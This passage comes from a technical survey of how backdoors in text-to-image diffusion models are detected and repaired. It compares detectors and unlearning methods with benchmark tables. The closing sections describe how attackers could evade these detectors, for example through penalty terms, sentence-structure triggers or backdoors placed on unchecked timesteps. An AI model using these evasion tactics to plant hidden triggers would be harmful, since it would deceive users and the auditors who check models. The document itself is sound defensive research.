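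Elijah adjusts a candidate pattern until the network's average output matches the fraction of the pattern that the attack would produce. It then generates pictures from noise containing the pattern. If nearly all the pictures look the same, the model probably has a backdoor with a fixed target.

TERD starts from a general formula for poisoned samples and solves for the trigger. A defender who has the trigger can then easily check starting noise for it. For example, a trigger that raises 100 noise values by 1 each shifts their average by ten standard deviations, so a cut-off halfway between the clean and triggered averages would misclassify about 3 draws in 10 million.

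The reconstructed trigger also guides repairs. According to *Backdoor Sentinel* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026), Elijah retrains the model to undo the shift the trigger causes, and Diff-Cleanse prunes parts of the network. Truong and Le presented PureDiffusion in 2025 as a framework for both defense and attack. It also reconstructs triggers, and an attacker can use the same search to find a stronger version of the original trigger.

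None of these methods can find a trigger word, because a word never appears in the starting noise. *Backdoor Defense in Diffusion Models via Spatial Attention Unlearning* (Jha, Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues, 2025) rules out all three for text-to-image models for this reason. Inference-time clipping has the same limitation. A search for one fixed pattern also fails when the trigger is in an input image.

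Most defences for Stable Diffusion wait for a prompt and check whether the model responds abnormally, because searching for trigger words would take far longer. A text encoder with 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion possible two-token triggers, and the defender would also have to recognise the attacker's target output when it appeared.

### Attention maps that look alike

Each word in a prompt has an attention map, which shows where that word most influences the picture. T2IShield (2024) uses the finding that a trigger can make all the words' maps look alike, because the target determines the whole picture.

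*Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the detector's two tests. One measures how far the maps are from their average and flags the prompt if the distance is too small. The other compares the maps in more detail, using the correlations between them. Both need access to the model's internal layers and a complete run of the sampler.

In a picture with four regions and a prompt with two words, "dog" might normally have the weights (0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1) and "beach" (0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9). Each map is then 0.8 away from the average of the two maps. If a trigger changes them to (0.55, 0.55, 0.45, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.45, 0.55, 0.55), the distance falls to 0.1.

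The test works less well when the backdoor changes only part of the picture. If it turns the dog into a cat, the cat and the beach still occupy different regions, so their maps remain distinct.

### Masking one word at a time

Zhai, Li and colleagues, in *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation Variation* (ICCV 2025), describe NaviT2I, a detector that measures how much each word changes the network's activity. Some of them had also worked on BadT2I.

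NaviT2I replaces one content word at a time with an empty token and runs only the first denoising step. For the k-th word, it computes

V_k = (average change in the neurons' outputs, summed over the layers)/(change in the text vectors)

Removing an important word normally changes the picture, so NaviT2I divides the effect of removing each word by the amount of meaning the word carries. This gives each word a value, V. The prompt's score is the largest V divided by the average of the others, leaving out the top quarter. The defender needs the model's weights and some clean prompts. NaviT2I sets its threshold at 1.2 standard deviations above the average score of those clean prompts.

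The table compares NaviT2I with T2IShield's correlation test and with UFID, which generates four pictures from altered versions of the prompt and flags the prompt if the pictures are too similar. The measure is AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random triggered prompt higher than a random clean one, which is 50% for a detector that guesses.

| Attack on Stable Diffusion 1.4 | T2IShield | UFID | NaviT2I |
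|---|---|---|---|
| RickRolling, whole prompt | 94.1% | 72.9% | 99.9% |
| RickRolling, style | 80.2% | 69.1% | 99.8% |
| VillanDiffusion, trigger "kitty" | 92.6% | 95.7% | 98.9% |
| BadT2I, patch, invisible character | 62.1% | 47.6% | 97.0% |
| BadT2I, patch, whole sentence as trigger | 70.7% | 62.4% | 89.7% |
| EvilEdit, object | 57.8% | 42.7% | 85.5% |

T2IShield and UFID did best when the backdoor's target replaced the whole image. EvilEdit was the hardest attack for T2IShield, UFID and NaviT2I to detect. NaviT2I classified only 71.7% of the EvilEdit test prompts correctly at the chosen threshold.

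NaviT2I is also fast. A typical caption has about six content words, so a check takes seven passes through the denoising network. Each check took 1.2 seconds on an RTX 3090 graphics card, compared with 7.5 for T2IShield and 33 for UFID. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, NaviT2I's AUROC was 99.9% against RickRolling's whole-prompt version and 82.8% against its style version.

The score depends on one word standing out. If six words have V values of 6, 1.2, 1.1, 1, 0.9 and 0.8, the score is about 6.3. If the trigger is spread over four words, with values of 6, 5.8, 5.6, 5.4, 1 and 0.9, the score falls to about 1.9, even though the backdoor affects the network just as strongly. A trigger based on sentence structure or meaning could escape detection this way.

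### Turning the attention up and down

Li and colleagues' detector, SET, disturbs the model on purpose. It multiplies the attention scores S in selected cross-attention layers by a number λ, so that the layer's output becomes

softmax(λS) · V

If two words have scores of 1 and 0, their usual weights are 0.73 and 0.27. Multiplying the scores by λ = 0.2 changes the weights to 0.55 and 0.45, while λ = 7 gives nearly all the weight to one word. SET uses five values of λ from 0.2 to 20 during the first five denoising steps and records how much the layers' outputs change. A small network learns the range of responses to 1,000 clean prompts, and SET flags any prompt whose response falls outside that range.

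Li and colleagues included an attack called IBA, whose trigger is the structure of a sentence and which tries to leave few traces inside the model. These are the AUROCs on Stable Diffusion 1.4:

| Attack | T2IShield | NaviT2I | SET |
|---|---|---|---|
| RickRolling | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| BadT2I | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| EvilEdit | 45.0% | 70.8% | 83.4% |
| IBA | 5.5% | 54.9% | 92.9% |

T2IShield's 5.5% means that it nearly always gave the triggered prompt a less suspicious score than the clean one. A defender could reverse the test for this attack, but wouldn't know in advance which attack the model contains.

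SET's lead is less useful in practice than it looks. Its scores separated the two groups well, but its threshold was in the wrong place and classified only 64.9% of the IBA test prompts correctly. The method is also very sensitive to its settings. The average AUROC was 95.1% with 1,000 clean prompts, but 61.8% with 800 and 44.5% with 1,200. Examining only the seventh denoising step, instead of the first five, reduced it to 68.3%. These erratic changes suggest that the default settings suit these particular attacks, and a defender facing an unknown attack could not tune them the same way.

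### Learning what normal denoising looks like

The September 2026 study *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* presents NDDL, a detector that doesn't rely on a single suspicious sign. It learns how an image normally develops during generation and flags prompts whose images develop differently.

At each step, NDDL summarises the attention maps, the latent and the predicted noise as a short list of numbers, r_t. These include how widely each attention head spreads its attention and how much fine detail the latent contains. A small network, trained only on clean prompts, predicts how the list will change by the next step. The error is

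E_t = (1/d) · ‖r_(t+1) − predicted r_(t+1)‖²

where d is the length of the list. NDDL averages the errors over short windows of about five steps and uses the highest average as the prompt's score. Averaging over the whole run would dilute a brief disturbance.

NDDL's AUROC was between 97.0% and 99.2% on both Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL for BadT2I, EvilEdit, MasqLoRA, RickRolling and STEBA. Its biggest improvement over earlier detectors was on STEBA, which trains only selected timesteps. On SDXL, NDDL reached 97.0% against STEBA, compared with 83.1% for the best earlier detector. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, the researchers tested NDDL only against RickRolling, and its AUROC was 92.7%.

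Against BadT2I, using the attention maps, latent or noise alone gave an AUROC of about 60%, while combining all three gave 99.2%. The middle of the denoising process was the most informative, which suggests that NaviT2I may miss some backdoors because it checks only the first step.

NDDL can also identify the trigger. It replaces each word in a suspicious prompt with words such as "the" or "with" and checks whether the score falls. On SDXL, it found the exact trigger in 98.2% of prompts with a one-token trigger and 84.3% of those with a full-sentence trigger.

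All of these methods require the model's weights. *Backdoor Sentinel* describes a detector for an auditor who can't get the weights but can get a log of the predicted noise from the company that runs the model. The detector measures the mean squared difference between successive noise predictions and flags a prompt if any difference is unusually large for that step. The threshold ranges from 2.5 standard deviations above the clean average at the most variable steps to 6 at the steadiest.

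The detection method's average AUROC was 90.8% on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 82.5% on SDXL. On SDXL, its AUROC against EvilEdit was only 65.3%. The log must also match the user's settings. Detection became much worse when the clean baseline came from a different guidance strength, so the auditor needs a separate baseline for each strength.

### Checking only the prompt and the picture

Customers of a hosted service usually have no logs. *BlackMirror* only requires sending prompts and viewing the generated images, so it could also test a service that doesn't give access to its model.

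BlackMirror compares the objects in the prompt, listed by a language model, with those in the picture, listed by a vision-language model. It looks for objects that are missing from the picture or that the prompt didn't mention. A tree in the background of a dog photo is usually harmless, so a second stage checks whether the difference persists. It removes correctly drawn objects from the prompt, generates five new pictures and checks each one with a question such as "Does the image contain a tree?" A backdoor's target should appear consistently, unlike a chance addition. Similar checks look for added patches and changed styles.

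The second stage is indispensable. Without it, BlackMirror flagged 93.1% of clean prompts, compared with 15.1% with it.

BlackMirror's tests follow BackdoorDM, the benchmark by Lin and colleagues, which evaluates different attacks on the same base model with the same methods. The table shows the share of triggered prompts that four detectors caught on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The last row gives the average share of clean prompts they flagged. This average includes tests of two attacks not listed here.

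| Attack and target | T2IShield | NaviT2I | UFID | BlackMirror |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VillanDiffusion, fixed picture | 88.6% | 88.0% | 83.3% | 100% |
| RickRolling, object | 65.7% | 94.0% | 100% | 100% |
| EvilEdit, object | 42.9% | 62.0% | 66.7% | 85.7% |
| BadT2I, object | 31.4% | 80.0% | 76.0% | 90.0% |
| BadT2I, patch | 18.2% | 92.0% | 84.0% | 96.0% |
| BadT2I, style | 4.0% | 84.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% |
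| False alarms | 45.3% | 9.3% | 48.8% | 15.1% |

UFID flagged nearly half of the clean prompts, so its respectable detection rates overstate its usefulness. BlackMirror detected more attacks than NaviT2I but raised more false alarms, so the better choice depends on how much harm a false alarm does.

EvilEdit was again the hardest attack for NaviT2I, UFID and BlackMirror to detect. It is also one of the less reliable attacks in BackdoorDM's tests, so some of the prompts counted as missed may have produced an ordinary cat or dog, with no sign of the backdoor for BlackMirror to detect.

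### One triggered prompt in 10,000

Half of the prompts in these tests contained a trigger. Triggers would be much rarer in real use, so most alarms would be false even if the detector rarely flagged a clean prompt.

Suppose that one prompt in 10,000 is triggered and that a detector catches 95% of triggered prompts and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. A service that receives a million prompts would see this:

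| | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered prompts | 100 | 95 |
| Clean prompts | 999,900 | 49,995 |

The detector flags about 500 clean prompts for each triggered prompt that arrives, and only 0.19% of its alarms are real. The rates measured for BlackMirror would give about 1,600 false alarms for each real one, and those measured for NaviT2I would give about 1,100.

For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one clean prompt in 10,500. Tests with a few hundred clean prompts can't establish such a low rate. BlackMirror had no false alarms against one attack, but a detector that wrongly flags 3% of clean prompts would still have about a 5% chance of passing 100 of them without a mistake.

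Running a second detector on the flagged prompts would reduce the number of false alarms. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about 90 real alarms and 2,500 false ones would remain. The mistakes would probably overlap, though, since an unusual prompt can cause errors in both detectors.

A service can also look for patterns across alarms. If hundreds of flagged prompts contain the same rare character, that character is worth investigating, even though each alarm alone is weak evidence. If the service flags 5% of all requests, blocking them would drive customers away, but rewriting the prompts or sending them to another model might bother very few people.

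### Rewriting the prompt

*PEPPER* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2025) rewrites prompts before they reach the image model, so it doesn't need access to the weights or have to identify which prompts are suspicious. The backdoor stays in the model, but the rewritten prompt is meant to avoid triggering it.

A backdoor can also respond to words whose vectors are similar to the trigger's, so replacing words in the prompt with synonyms isn't enough. Synonym replacement and ordinary paraphrasing both left the attack success rate of one EvilEdit backdoor at about 100%. PEPPER therefore uses a language model to substitute words that differ in meaning but describe something that looks similar. For example, "latte coffee" becomes "creamy caramel-colored steamed milk beverage".

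PEPPER also adds small details to the prompt, which makes it longer. At each position in the picture, the attention weights across the words add up to 1, so if all the words received equal weight, a trigger would get 1/5 of the attention in a five-word prompt and 1/20 in a twenty-word one. The table shows how often Stable Diffusion produced the target, as judged by CLIP. The short prompts were "a photo of" plus the trigger, and the long ones were captions from a standard dataset.

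| Attack and trigger | Short prompts | Short, with PEPPER | Long prompts | Long, with PEPPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RickRolling, Armenian letter | 100% | 0% | 67% | 0% |
| Textual Inversion, "beautiful car" | 100% | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| VillanDiffusion, "sks" | 56% | 0% | 43% | 3% |
| VillanDiffusion, "latte coffee" | 97% | 100% | 100% | 81% |
| EvilEdit, "beautiful cat" | 100% | 32% | 2% | 3% |

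The "latte coffee" backdoor survived, probably because a wide range of related descriptions also triggered it. Running UFID on the rewritten prompts reduced the backdoor's success rate on long prompts to 9%. UFID suits this attack because the target is always the same picture.

PEPPER's rewritten prompts change what the user asked for. In one example, a beautiful car became a "stunning metallic chariot". In another, the rewritten prompt left out the placeholder "[V]", which was a trigger in that test. A user who had taught the model to draw their own dog under such a name would no longer get that dog. The FID for ordinary captions also rose, from 23.4 to 31.8 in the RickRolling tests.

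### Removing the effect of a known trigger

Jha and colleagues assume that the defender already knows the trigger and has the weights. Their method, spatial attention unlearning, compares pictures generated with and without it. The difference between the average latents is

h_t = μ_p − μ_c

where μ_p is the average with the trigger and μ_c the average without it. The size of h_t at each position shows where the trigger changes the picture. For a new image, the method looks for regions that resemble this change, replaces much of their latent with the clean version and blurs the borders.

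The reported removal rate for BadT2I's patch backdoor on Stable Diffusion 1.4 was 100%. This is a favourable case for removal because the patch always appears in the same corner. A backdoor that changes a dog into a cat affects a different region each time and may alter the whole composition.

The method's main weakness is that the defender must already know the trigger. A defender who knows it could delete it from every prompt and get the clean picture without any blending. Despite its name, the method corrects latents and does not retrain the weights, so it doesn't produce a repaired checkpoint to share.

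A later method by some of the same researchers, *Sealing the Backdoor* (2025), does retrain the model. According to Wang and colleagues, the backdoored model serves as its own teacher. The teacher copy receives the prompt without the trigger, and the student copy learns to make the same noise prediction when the trigger is present. This reverses BadT2I's training, and it too requires knowing the trigger.

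### Repairing the weights from one flagged prompt

The repair method in *Backdoor Sentinel* needs one prompt that activates the backdoor, but the defender doesn't have to know which words in it form the trigger. A language model writes 100 longer prompts that each contain the original text unchanged, so each one includes the trigger.

The defender then generates two pictures for each prompt, one with the backdoored model and one with a clean reference model. The training loss is

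L = ‖ε_θ(x_ref,t, t, c) − ε‖² + 0.1 · cos(ε_θ(x_ref,t, t, c), ε_θ(x_poison,t, t, c))

Here x_ref,t and x_poison,t are noisy versions of the clean and backdoored pictures, and c is the triggered prompt. The first term trains the network to denoise the correct picture. The second pushes its predictions for the two pictures apart, which disrupts the denoising path to the target. Training covers only the denoising steps where the detector found disturbances.

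Fifty training steps took about three minutes on an A100 graphics card. These are the success rates on Stable Diffusion 1.4:

| Attack | Before repair | First term only | Both terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I patch, invisible character | 100% | 43.9% | 0% |
| BadT2I patch, whole sentence as trigger | 100% | 54.4% | 0% |
| EvilEdit, dog becomes zebra | 46.8% | 18.7% | 4% |
| DreamBooth, dog becomes a toy | 92.9% | 39.6% | 2% |

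The average FID on clean prompts hardly changed, from 42.9 before the repair to 42.4 afterwards. On SDXL, the repair reduced EvilEdit's success rate from 65.1% to 5.5%, but the FID on clean prompts rose for all four attacks, by up to 6.4 points.

Editing the suspected words out of the model was riskier. UCE, which maps those words to empty text, reduced EvilEdit's success rate to 0.6% but worsened the clean FID from 36.3 to 112.4. EvilEdit had already overwritten the meaning of "beautiful dog", so erasing the phrase couldn't restore its original meaning. *Backdoor Sentinel* uses reference pictures to supply that meaning.

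The method works only if the reference model can draw what the prompt describes, which it may not be able to do if the suspicious model specialises in a private character. Each repair also starts from a prompt that the defender has found, so a model with several unrelated backdoors would probably need several repairs, and any backdoor that nobody had triggered would remain.

### Does ordinary fine-tuning remove a backdoor?

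Fine-tuning on clean data does not reliably remove a backdoor. BadT2I's patch backdoor and EvilEdit's changes both remained after fine-tuning. On a backdoored ControlNet, fine-tuning worked much better for faces than for varied pictures.

A likely reason is that clean training data rarely contains the trigger. Without it, the network gets no feedback on how it responds to the trigger, and the weights responsible may change little. That would explain why BadT2I's patch disappeared quickly once the clean captions contained the trigger.

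Training on prompts that contain the trigger doesn't always remove the backdoor. The training in the "first term only" column above, which is close to ordinary fine-tuning on triggered prompts paired with correct pictures, left an average attack success rate of 39.2%. Longer training can remove the backdoor more fully but can also make clean images worse. When Wang and colleagues applied both terms to every timestep, the sentence-triggered patch appeared 41.8% of the time after 50 steps and 0.3% after 200, while the clean FID rose from 44.7 to 50.6.

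### Why results from separate papers can't be ranked

The same detector can get very different scores against the same attack. These are the AUROCs that four papers report for NaviT2I against EvilEdit:

| Source of the result | Model | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Zhai and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 85.5% |
| Li and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 70.8% |
| *Backdoor Sentinel* | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 74.8% |
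| *Backdoor Sentinel* | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 69.7% |
| *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics* | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 95.5% |
| *Backdoor Sentinel* | SDXL | 55.6% |
| *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics* | SDXL | 96.4% |

One paper reports that NaviT2I is barely better than guessing on SDXL, while another reports that it is nearly perfect. Because results for the same method can differ this much between papers, the gap between NDDL's 98.7% and *Backdoor Sentinel*'s 65.3% on the same attack is not a reliable measure of how much better NDDL is.

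The choice of prompts probably explains part of the difference. NaviT2I's developers kept only triggered prompts that produced EvilEdit's target. In *Backdoor Sentinel*, the attack succeeded only 46.8% of the time before repair. If a detector recognised every success and guessed on the failures, its AUROC would be about 73%, because 0.468 + 0.532 × 0.5 = 0.734. *Backdoor Sentinel* also compared prompts about beautiful dogs with clean prompts that contained no dogs, so reacting to the subject could raise or lower a detector's score.

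Attack success rates also depend on prompt length. Using the same trigger, Chew and colleagues measured a 100% success rate for EvilEdit on short prompts and 2% on long ones. A defence tested on long prompts will therefore appear to stop an attack that would have failed anyway, while tests on short prompts will make the attack look powerful. BackdoorDM reduces such differences by standardising the models, targets and judges, but its results still apply only to the prompts and settings it includes.

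### Attackers who know the defence

Defenders sometimes test their methods against an attacker who knows how they work. Wang and colleagues trained a backdoored model with a penalty for sudden changes between noise predictions, which their detector uses as a sign of a backdoor. A stronger penalty made the backdoor harder to detect but the pictures much worse, with or without the trigger.

Zhai and colleagues tried to defeat NaviT2I by using a biblical writing style as the trigger. The backdoor worked only 28.5% of the time and activated on 16.3% of ordinary prompts, so the test is weak evidence of how NaviT2I would handle a well-made trigger of this kind. IBA provides better evidence because it was designed to hide the traces that detectors use, and NaviT2I performed close to chance against it. SemBD, which uses a meaning as its trigger, also evaded an attention-based detector about three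 quarters of the time when the attack's target consisted of several related things.

In the NDDL paper's own comparison on SDXL, NDDL had the best results against every attack except EvilEdit, where an earlier detector did slightly better. But the paper doesn't test NDDL against an attacker who knows how it works. Such an attacker could add NDDL's prediction error to the training loss, much as Wang and colleagues did with noise changes. It is unknown whether the backdoor would still work and whether picture quality would hold up.

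An attacker might also move the backdoor to timesteps that a detector doesn't check. *Backdoor Sentinel* normally ignores the 400 least noisy of the 1,000 timesteps. When Wang and colleagues trained BadT2I only on those steps, the backdoor never worked, which supports ignoring them in a model that runs the whole process. But the SDXL refiner runs only the 200 least noisy steps, all of which are ignored, so a defender would have to test it separately with a detector calibrated for those steps.
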